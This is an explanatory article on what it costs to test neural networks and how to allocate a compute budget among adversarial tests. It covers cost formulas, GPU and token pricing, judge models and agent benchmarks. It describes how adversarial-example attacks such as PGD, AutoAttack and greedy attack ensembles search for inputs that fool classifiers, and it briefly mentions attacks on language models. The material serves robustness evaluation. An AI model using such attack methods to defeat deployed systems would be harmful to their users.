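# Testing deep neural networks on a limited compute budget: what test runs cost and how to choose which adversarial tests to run

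## What is run, labelled and paid for when a deep network is tested

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes, and there can be thousands of them in a small network or billions in a large one. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of example data. Testing a network means running it on inputs from outside that training data and checking the outputs. Each computation of an output from an input is called a *forward pass*. In a forward pass, an image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results on, and the last layer gives a probability for every class the picture might belong to.

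The *test suite* is the full set of inputs the tester wants results for. Standard image suites hold 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, but Facebook used about 220,000 face images to test its DeepFace recognition system, as Zhou, Li and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Testing of a Deep Learning Model through Input Reduction*. Testing on that scale takes computing time, people's time and money, and the tester's *budget* of any one of these may be too small for the full suite.

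### Why testers run a network instead of reading it

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so a reviewer can read them and a tester can check that every line has run at least once. That check is nearly worthless for a network, because the code is only the multiplication routine and all of it runs on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they examined, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons. Whether the network answers correctly depends on its weights, which nobody can read as rules.

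An alternative to testing is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range. It works on small networks but is hard to scale to larger ones. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason testing remains the practical choice. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for agents that learn to act by trial and error, because verifying their behaviour is NP-complete and no known method for such problems stays fast as they grow.

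Each run of the network shows testers its output for only one input, and a very similar input can produce a different output. The extreme case is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. Byun and colleagues describe a picture that any person would call an ostrich but that a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence. The tester usually caps the alteration at a *perturbation size*, written ε, for example by letting no pixel change by more than a fixed amount. To find such an input, a typical attack starts from an ordinary test picture, works out which pixel changes would push the output towards a wrong answer, makes them, and repeats. Working out the changes often takes a *backward pass*, which computes gradients (how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly). Every forward or backward pass counts as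 one *query*, and an attack may use thousands of queries on one picture.

### Three costs, and which of them dominates

Testing a small classifier on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits has an *execution cost* (running the network) and a *labelling cost* (finding out whether its outputs are right). If the budget does not cover everything, there is also a *selection cost* (deciding which pictures to run or label).

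Running the tests takes seconds. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a method that scores every picture from the classifier's output probabilities and picks the 200 least certain. It took about 25 seconds for seven suites of 10,000 digits, or three and a half seconds a suite. Computing the score takes little arithmetic, so most of that time was presumably spent on forward passes. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) reports about 5 seconds for scores of this kind on the same digits.

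If a person needs five seconds to look at a digit and type what it is, labelling the suite takes almost 14 hours, about ten thousand times as long as running it. The five seconds is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. Some inputs are also harder to label than digits. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without executing it, and executing it in a protected environment is slow too.

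Labelling only 200 digits would take 17 minutes, which makes testing on a subset attractive, but choosing the subset also takes time. Picking at random takes almost none. Zhang and colleagues needed about 140 seconds a suite to compute a "surprise" score, which measures how far the network's internal activity on a picture lies from its activity on the training data. It takes this long because the method has to record that activity for the entire training set. The slowest method in their comparison took about six minutes a suite on the digits. On a larger network and 10,000 colour photographs, Zhou and colleagues report that one published method took more than 3 hours to choose its subset, while their own took 376 seconds.

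Spending three hours of machine time to select tests may be worthwhile if it saves days of expert labelling. It is not worthwhile if the labels already exist and the tester only wants to avoid running the network, because running every test would be quicker. Many selection methods cannot save execution anyway. *CAFD* (2026), which compares several of them, notes that each must process the entire test set once to rank the inputs. If the ranking uses the network's outputs, the tester must run the network on every input before selecting any.

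Adversarial testing increases compute relative to labelling, even for the digit classifier. As long as ε is small, an altered 7 is still a 7, so the tester can reuse the original label and only the number of runs grows. At 1,000 queries per picture, the 10,000 pictures need 10 million queries, and the running time rises from three and a half seconds to about an hour. A network that takes five minutes to run the plain suite would need about three and a half days. Larger alterations require more labelling work, because someone has to check that the original label still applies.

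In driving simulators, by contrast, running the tests takes much longer than labelling the results. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two automated driving systems in simulators with realistic physics, where a single scenario took from tens of seconds to several minutes. A program checked for collisions, violations of the minimum safe distance and dangerously short times to collision, so no person had to judge the results. At one minute each, 10,000 scenarios would occupy a simulator for about a week, while labelling them would cost almost nothing. Each search for failures in an emergency-braking scenario was given three hours, enough for about 180 runs at that rate.

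The time needed to test a steering network depends on how it is run. A tester can run it offline on recorded road pictures, which is as quick as running any other image network, or online in a simulator that responds to every steering command. According to *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), online testing may take a very long time when a search procedure has to call the simulator repeatedly.

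For language models, the balance between execution and labelling costs depends on the task. A model computes its answer in small pieces called tokens, so one call costs far more than one pass through a digit classifier. If a program can check the answer, say by comparing it with a key or by running the code the model wrote, execution makes up most of the cost. Otherwise, both costs are high. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) describes that situation for models that look for security holes in code, where computation is expensive and confirming an answer on unseen code may take a security analyst. Some testers use a second model, called a judge, to check answers. Running the judge is still a labelling cost, because its purpose is to find out whether the answer was right. Agents raise execution costs further, because one *rollout*, a complete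 attempt at a task, usually involves many calls to the model.

Labelling and execution also differ in how often they must be repeated. A picture of a digit needs to be labelled only once, because its label stays correct when the network changes. The tests must be run again on every new version of the network, and Zhou and colleagues observe that developers run the same suite repeatedly while they adjust a design. If the model writes free text, the labelling must be repeated too, because the labels apply to its outputs and the next version will write something else.

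### How the concern with cost arose

Early researchers on network testing were more concerned with what the tests missed. Pei and colleagues argued that randomly chosen pictures exercise only a small part of what a network has learned, and that adversarial examples do little better because they are limited to tiny changes. They proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that a set of inputs activates above some threshold, and built a search for inputs that raise it. For example, the search found that a steering network turned correctly in one road scene but steered into the guardrail in a slightly darker copy.

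In 2017, Pei and colleagues called the human effort of labelling "prohibitively expensive" and got around it by running several networks built for the same task and looking for disagreements. If one network steers a car left and the others steer right, at least one is wrong. This method needed fewer labels but more execution, though the extra computation was small. On a commodity laptop, it found, on average, one input that exposed an error within one second.

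Two years later, Byun and colleagues focused on labelling. They reasoned that inputs are abundant but a program usually cannot supply the right answers, because if it could, nobody would need the network. They proposed ranking inputs by signs of uncertainty in the network's computation and labelling the most uncertain first. Their argument about labelling is a good one for digits or medical scans, where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, but it does not apply to driving, where detecting a collision is far easier than avoiding one.

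Much of the field has since focused on labelling effort. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Cordy, Ma and colleagues, defines its subject as testing with low labelling effort. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still weighs the cost of one more label against the value of what it may reveal, and its formula leaves out the cost of running the network.

The computing needed to run tests was at first a secondary concern. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) mentioned that generating test inputs is also computationally intensive, and Zhou and colleagues added the repeated runs during development. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) argues directly that running networks takes so much computing that it limits how many adversarial tests can be run, so testers should run only the promising ones. Its evidence fits this argument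 loosely. It cites work by Zolfagharian and colleagues on agents trained by trial and error, but its own experiments use classifiers of small pictures of digits and clothing, which take very little computing to run. The argument is much stronger for simulators and language models, which the paper did not test.

### Mispredictions and faults

A *misprediction* is a wrong output on one input. A *fault* is an underlying cause of mispredictions, and one fault can produce many of them. A classifier that handles crossed sevens badly, for example, will misclassify hundreds of them. Papers often don't distinguish between faults and mispredictions. Byun and colleagues, for instance, report a "percentage of fault detection" that counts every input on which the network errs.

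Inspecting a network's weights does not reveal its faults, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the number of faults from mispredicted inputs. They convert each input into a list of features, cluster the lists, and treat each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained networks on 85% of a cluster and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out members rose by 67 to 87 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on the other clusters. The clusters therefore reflect real differences among the mispredictions, though the gains on other clusters suggest that their causes partly overlap.

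Counting clusters of errors instead of individual errors can reverse the ranking of two selection methods. Zhang and colleagues used the surprise score to choose subsets of 50 to 200 film reviews, 125 on average. The network got 123 of those 125 wrong, but the errors fell into only two clusters. Subsets drawn at random contained just 21 errors, which came from four clusters.

### Three purposes that pull apart

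A tester may want a small subset of the test suite to find faults, to estimate how often the network fails, or to choose data for retraining. Zhang and colleagues formulate these aims as separate problems. Let *T* be the test suite, *S* the chosen subset, and acc the share of inputs the network gets right. The labelling budget fixes the size of *S*.

- **Finding faults:** choose *S* so that acc(*S*) is as low as possible.
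- **Estimating performance:** choose *S* so that the gap |acc(*S*) − acc(*T*)| is as small as possible.
- **Guiding retraining:** choose *S* so that the network, once retrained with it, has the highest possible accuracy on the rest of *T*.

(The formula for finding faults really counts mispredictions, which is why they count clusters as well.)

Finding faults and estimating accuracy call for different test subsets. Suppose the classifier gets 9,500 of the 10,000 digits right. A perfect fault-finding subset of 100 digits would contain 100 errors, so treating it as a random sample would put the accuracy at zero. A random subset of 100 would give a decent estimate of accuracy but contain only about five errors to study.

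Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods for choosing test inputs across 22 classification settings. The surprise score found the most mispredictions, about 105 per subset, but it was the worst at estimating accuracy, with an average error of 73 percentage points compared with about 2 for random choice. It was also the worst method for choosing retraining data. Retraining on its subsets lowered accuracy on the remaining inputs by 0.28 points on average, while the best method raised it by 4.37.

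The conflict is greatest for methods that select only the top-ranked inputs. A tester can instead sample inputs at random, with known probabilities that are higher for suspicious inputs, and then weight the results to represent the whole suite. Asgari and colleagues tried statistical sampling strategies on 17 models for classifying code and found that the strategies made accuracy estimates more robust without systematically reducing the number of failures found.

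## Estimating the cost of running a test suite

A tester can estimate the cost of a test in advance by multiplying a few numbers:

total cost = *V* × *R* × *n* × *a* × (*t* × *c* + *j*)

- *n* is the number of inputs.
- *a* is the number of attempts at each input.
- *t* is the number of passes through the network per attempt or, for a language model, the number of tokens.
- *c* is the cost of one pass or one token.
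- *j* is the cost of judging the outcome of one attempt.
- *R* is the number of times the tester runs the whole test.
- *V* is the number of model versions under test.

The unit can be seconds, dollars or GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processor, is the kind of chip that runs most networks, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for an hour.)

For the attack on the digit classifier in the previous section, *n* is 10,000 pictures, *a* is 1, *t* is 1,000 queries, *c* is about 0.35 milliseconds and *j* is zero, which gives a running time of about an hour. Running the attack from five random starting points on each of ten versions of the classifier would take about two days.

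The number of attempts can be hard to predict. Testers of language models often stop attacking as soon as an attempt succeeds, so *a* depends on how well the model resists. With a limit of ten attempts, a tester makes two on average if each has a 50% chance of success, and eight if each has a 5% chance. Testing the safer model therefore takes four times as much compute, and a cautious estimate uses the limit for *a*.

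### Counting operations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that relates each token of a text to the tokens before it. If a transformer has *N* weights, also called parameters, a forward pass over *L* tokens takes roughly

*C* ≈ 2 × *N* × *L*

arithmetic operations. The factor of 2 is there because the network uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this approximation to compare attacks on language models by the computing they need, and they count a backward pass as two forward passes. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for any one token. For those, *N* should include only the weights in use.

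For a model with 70 billion parameters, running one prompt of 1,000 tokens, including the answer, takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A suite of 10,000 such prompts takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The approximation leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. This step takes more computation as the text gets longer. *LongCapHarness* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long texts, includes it by replacing *N* with *N* + (layers × text length × width), where the width is how many numbers the model keeps for each token. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so attention adds less than 1% to its operation count at 1,000 tokens but nearly doubles the count at 100,000.

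### From operations to GPU-hours

An Nvidia H100, a chip that many testers rent, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed the example would take 1,400 seconds, or 0.4 GPU-hours. *LongCapHarness* used a rental price of $3.85 per H100-hour in November 2026, and at that price the example would cost $1.50.

In practice, the chip runs far below that speed when a model writes text. Reading a prompt is efficient because all its tokens are known from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for every token. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip must fetch all the weights again for each one.

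The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so they have to be split between at least two H100s. Each chip can fetch about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. Fetching the weights once takes about 42 milliseconds of chip time, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 milliseconds. If the model wrote all 1,000 tokens itself and handled one prompt at a time, it would have to fetch the weights again for each token. The suite would then take about 116 GPU-hours and cost about $450, even though the number of operations would be the same as before.

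The usual remedy is batching, which means running many prompts at once so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. A batch of 32 would cut the 116 GPU-hours to just under four. Keeping the chip's arithmetic units fully busy would take a batch of about 300, but the memory must also hold intermediate results for every prompt in the batch, and long texts soon fill it.

A cost estimate therefore needs an assumption about what share of the peak speed the test will reach. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing an open model on HELM, a large suite of language-model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, took up to 4,200 GPU-hours. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM used that much to process about 581 million tokens, or roughly 4% of the peak speed of its A100 chips. At 4% of peak, the 70-billion-parameter example would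 take about 10 GPU-hours and cost $37. Newer software can get much closer to the peak speed, but a budget that assumes the peak will be too small.

Operation counts are still useful for comparing tests because, unlike running times, they don't depend on the hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the choice of GPU, software and batch size can change running times by orders of magnitude. Chips also differ in more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its list of publications, *Our latest work*, that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

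Rental prices vary too, so an estimate should include the price it assumes. Hugging Face assumed $2.50 for an H100-hour in April 2026. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used $14.21 an hour for the newer B200 chip.

### Paying by the token

Most companies that sell access to language models through a programming interface (API) charge by the token. The tester doesn't need to make assumptions about hardware, but has to count tokens read and tokens written separately, because written tokens cost more. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-6-sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If the tokens in the 10,000-prompt suite are half prompt and half answer, the bill is $60. Many models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for it at the rate for written tokens. Five thousand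 tokens of reasoning per prompt would add $500.

Calls to small and open models can be very cheap. In an experiment reported in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), 16,564 short calls to eight models cost $5.35 in total. There, 0.81 million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost 10 cents. At that rate the example suite would cost about $1.20, which is less than the cost of renting the chips, even if they ran at full speed. The provider can fill its batches with prompts from many customers, and may also save by using 8-bit numbers. A tester who needs only the model's answers should get an API price before renting chips. Tests that use gradients or the network's internal activity still need rented chips, because APIs rarely make these available.

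The same experiment shows why a budget needs room for contingencies. The follow-up experiments cost about $45, eight times as much as the main one, because they used more expensive model versions and many calls had to be repeated after returning answers in the wrong format.

An agent's input tokens grow faster than the length of its task, because each call normally has to include everything that has happened so far. If a rollout takes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the last call has 20,000 input tokens and the whole rollout has 210,000. Doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the total.

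Providers offer a discount, called caching, on text that the model has already processed. For GPT-6-sol, storing the text costs $2.50 per million tokens and rereading it costs 20 cents per million. With caching, the input for the 20-call rollout costs about 9 cents instead of 42. An estimate that ignores caching can be several times too high, but the discount is only safe to count on if the testing software uses caching.

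### What judging adds

The judge often takes more compute to run than the model it judges. In the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, the model under test generated roughly 180 to 320 tokens per response, while the judge read about 2,000, including its instructions. If both models have 8 billion parameters and the response has 250 tokens, the judge uses eight times as many operations as the model under test.

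Their running times give a rough check on this accounting. One of their attacks sends the model a prompt built from a template at each step. Another uses gradients, and each step takes a backward pass plus forward passes on 128 candidate texts of about 100 tokens. Under the formula, with the judge included, a step of the gradient attack should take about seven times as much compute as a step of the template attack. Template runs took roughly 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours and gradient runs took 3 to 10, so the ratio is about right. A tester who counted only steps would have budgeted the same amount of compute for both.

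*GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well language models work out what users are interested in, reports a similar imbalance. For a model with 8 billion parameters, generating the answers took 54 H100-hours and judging them took 108. Judging that did not depend on the model under test took about another 760 H100-hours.

The choice of judge can affect the budget more than any other choice. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face reports that one attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in API fees. Grading it cost $66 with the smaller o3-mini as judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1, or about two thirds of the combined cost of the attempt and its grading.

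The judge costs the same however cheap the model under test is, so it also sets a minimum for the total cost. *MedHELM* (2025) tested nine models on 35 medical benchmarks and had a jury of language models grade the answers. The estimated cost ranged only from $805 to $1,806 per model, even though the models' token prices were much further apart. Presumably the jury accounts for most of the $805. Both figures are upper limits, since the estimate assumes that every model writes as much as its settings allow.

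### What published tests have cost

Running HELM cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in API fees in 2022, and Hugging Face puts the total for all 30 models at about $100,000, including computing time. Those tests consisted of single questions and answers, and the range came mainly from differences in token prices. The cost of testing agents also varies because some read and write more tokens than others.

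*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public cost figures for testing agents. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, and each used 115,000 tokens on average. A short call in *The Paradox of Robustness* cost about 0.03 cents, so an average rollout cost nearly 6,000 times as much.

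The average is a poor guide to any particular test. Hugging Face collected the following costs for running one agent once through all the tasks of a benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest agent | Most expensive agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.19 | $77 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | $2 | $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $4 | $1,600 |
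| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $5 | $1,610 |

Part of the spread in cost comes from the models' prices. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The rest comes from the scaffold, the set of prompts, tools and control software that turns a model into an agent. For example, a scaffold that sends the model a full copy of every web page uses far more tokens than one that sends an extract.

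On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and completed 42%. A tester can't always choose the cheaper combination, because a company about to release the first agent would learn little about how it will fail by testing the second. Swapping only the scaffold also changes the result, since Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

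Spending more on the same agent does not reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings for how long a model reasons, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A tester who can choose the setting should try both on a few tasks before paying for the higher one on the whole suite.

Public test results are incomplete because runs are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 rollouts with 54 models, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because of the expense. Running one agent on eight of the benchmarks typically costs about $800 in API fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

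Some agents also use a lot of computing outside the model, which adds a term inside the brackets of the formula. In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and has 24 hours on a GPU to train models for each. Hugging Face prices those 1,800 GPU-hours at $2,700 and the whole run at about $5,500, so the agent's own experiments account for about half the cost. Simulated driving is a more extreme case, since the simulator takes up almost all the time.

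### Repeated runs and new versions

Most of these costs cover running each task only once. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Hugging Face estimates that running every combination on the leaderboard eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

The extra runs show how consistently an agent succeeds, which a single run cannot. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent succeeded in 60% of single runs but completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of completing each task on every run, it would have completed fewer than 2% of them all eight times. It must therefore handle some tasks almost every time and others much less reliably. The 25% matters more than the 60% to a company that wants to let the agent rebook flights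 unsupervised.

Repeated runs are already routine on cheaper tests. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Price of Progress* that Epoch AI runs many models 8 to 16 times on a benchmark, so they divide the token counts by the number of runs to get the cost of one run. A tester who starts from a published cost should check whether it covers one run or all of them.

Testing each new version of a model multiplies the cost again. Pythia, a family of small language models made for research, includes 154 snapshots from the training of each of its 16 models. Testing all 2,464 snapshots at $10 each would cost almost $25,000, and according to a study that Hugging Face cites, evaluating snapshots can cost more than training the model. Few testers need every snapshot, but a company that plans to retest after each update should multiply the cost of one run by the number of updates it expects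 in a year, because it may not be able to afford the same test every month.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

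Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The rise is less certain than the fall because it is estimated from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

The two trends are compatible because they follow different models. The 13-fold fall is between the first model to reach a score and the cheapest later model to reach it. The rise is between successive record-holders, and the newer one is often larger or reasons for longer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. In the formula, *c* falls but *t* rises faster. Harder tests also raise the cost,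 since an agent that can work for hours needs tasks that take hours.

The price of long tasks also may not fall as quickly as that of exam questions. All five of Roodman and Bye's benchmarks consist of questions or puzzles. The closest evidence on agents in Gundlach and colleagues' data comes from SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software problems. They estimate that the price there falls 4.7-fold a year, but they have data on so few models that the true figure could be anything from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise.

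*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much smaller decline. Zhu looked at the prices of all models on sale, adjusted for ability, instead of only the cheapest model at each ability level. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, but did not fall between January and July 2026. The data were too limited to establish any decline in the price per completed task. The study uses list prices, so it misses discounts such as those for caching.

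Zhu also found that the price of a token from the *same* model drops by only about 7% a year. This figure matters most to someone who has to test a particular model. Suppose a test costs $10,000 on the day a model is released. A year later, if the 13-fold trend holds for that kind of task, some other model might perform equally well on it for about $770. Testing the original model would still cost about $9,300. There are exceptions, such as o3, whose price had dropped by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote, but a tester cannot count on such a drop.

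Waiting therefore helps with only some questions. A researcher who wants to know what a certain level of ability makes possible can wait for a cheaper model that has it. A tester who has to say whether a new model is safe to release must pay for the tests on release day, when the model is likely to be at its most expensive. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities could cost millions of dollars a year, but argues that society needs it anyway because the same abilities soon become cheap enough for almost anyone to use. If nobody pays for the early tests, people may not have good information about a dangerous ability until it is already widespread.

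Falling prices lower the cost of every part of a test that doesn't have to run on the new model being tested. Any model that is accurate enough can grade the responses, and any model that is good enough at writing attack prompts can supply them. As those models get cheaper, running the tested model takes up a larger share of the budget, and the remaining ways to save are to run it on fewer inputs, make fewer attempts at each input or repeat the test less often.

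## Dividing a fixed budget between more inputs and stronger attacks

The compute needed for an adversarial test of an image classifier is roughly proportional to the number of pictures multiplied by the number of queries per picture. A budget of ten million queries allows 1,000 queries on each of 10,000 pictures, or 10,000 queries on each of 1,000. An attack with few queries per picture may miss errors that a longer search would find, but a test on few pictures gives a result that depends heavily on which ones the tester happened to draw. The best division depends on how many more errors the attack finds with extra queries.

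### How an attack searches

Most attacks on image classifiers try to raise a *loss*, a number that grows as the network does worse on a picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient. The attack then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

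new picture = clip(current picture + α × sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping brings it back to the limit. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Testers usually set ε to 8/255 for these images, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

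The gradient is only accurate close to the current picture, so one large step is a weak attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the usual 20 to 100 steps take about 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the picture once (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025, *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*).

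PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a point with higher loss exists elsewhere within ε. Testers therefore restart it from several randomly altered copies of the picture. Five restarts of 100 steps each take 1,000 queries.

Restarts help little if the gradient is useless. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that this can happen just because a network's class scores are large. The network converts these scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change its decisions, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One published network with very large scores classified 81% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly without an attack and almost 80% under an attack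 on cross-entropy, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40%.

No single attack works best in every case. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues split well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, nearly all of them new. Which attacks worked best depended on the data, the kind of alteration allowed and whether the network had been trained to resist attacks. Testers therefore run several attacks on each picture and count the network as robust on that picture only if none of them succeeds.

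### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which became the standard test. It uses the same settings for every network, so the tester has nothing to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of *defences* (networks built or trained to resist adversarial examples), ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Attack | How it searches | Work on a surviving picture | Queries |
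| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD | PGD on cross-entropy, halving the step size when progress stalls | 100 steps | 200 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | Pushes the picture towards nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores | 9 × 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps | at least 1,800 |
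| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients | 5,000 tries | 5,000 |

These settings add up to at least 8,800 queries for a picture that survives every attack. Each attack skips pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack or that an earlier attack has broken, so a robust network takes many more queries to test than a weak one. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) counted 64.1 million passes for 10,000 pictures on a network with 66% robust accuracy, compared with 5.4 million on a network with 1.35%.

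*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent counts. Across 30 defences and several kinds of perturbation, AutoAttack used between 183 and 7,566 queries per picture, the highest being for a network with 77% robust accuracy. The count rises by about 98 queries for every percentage point of robust accuracy, which implies about 9,800 queries for each surviving picture. (The difference from 8,800 is presumably mostly due to FAB, which makes extra forward passes.) A tester who expects 60% robust accuracy can therefore plan on about 5,900 queries per picture.

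The running time also depends on the size of the network. *GREAT Score* (2023) timed AutoAttack on 15 CIFAR-10 networks at 3.6 to 61 seconds per picture. At the slower rate, the full suite would take a week. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network.

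AutoAttack's early results justified the compute it uses. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks whose creators had published robust accuracies, and it found a lower figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was from 64% to zero. For the one network where it did not find a lower figure, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published result. The original researchers had obtained that result with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which is 36,000 steps, or about 72,000 queries, per picture.

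Most of AutoAttack's queries usually achieve very little. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in that study still classified 59.54% of the pictures correctly after targeted Auto-PGD alone, and 59.53% after all four attacks. FAB and Square Attack account for about four fifths of the computation on a picture that withstands every attack, so running them on this network took a lot of computation for almost no gain. But on a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, targeted Auto-PGD left 32% correctly classified, FAB broke nothing and Square Attack brought the figure down to 20%. All four together brought it to 18.5%, while the network's creators had published 52.4%. Testers can't know in advance which kind of network they have, so a gradient-free attack is worth running on at least some of the pictures.

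### Building an attack to fit the budget

AutoAttack has no setting for a smaller budget, so testers cut it down by hand. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images (2,500), cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on RobustBench. The difference may come partly from the weaker attack and partly from the choice of images, since the paper tested every network on the same ones and an easy selection would raise all their accuracies.

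A more systematic approach is to choose attacks by how much each one adds per query. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) does this with a procedure called AutoAE. Starting with no attacks, AutoAE compares every available attack at several lengths in each round and adds the attack and length that break the most additional pictures per step. This method is called greedy because it chooses each addition without planning for later ones.

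Greedy selection works well here because attacks overlap, so an attack breaks fewer new pictures when the set already contains more attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang used this property to prove that the resulting set breaks at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many pictures as the best possible set with the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the network and pictures used to build the set, but they also tested the method on other defences. They built one set for each of two kinds of perturbation, using a single, fairly weak defence each time, and applied the sets to 45 stronger defences. The results were at least as good as those of earlier attack sets in all but one case.

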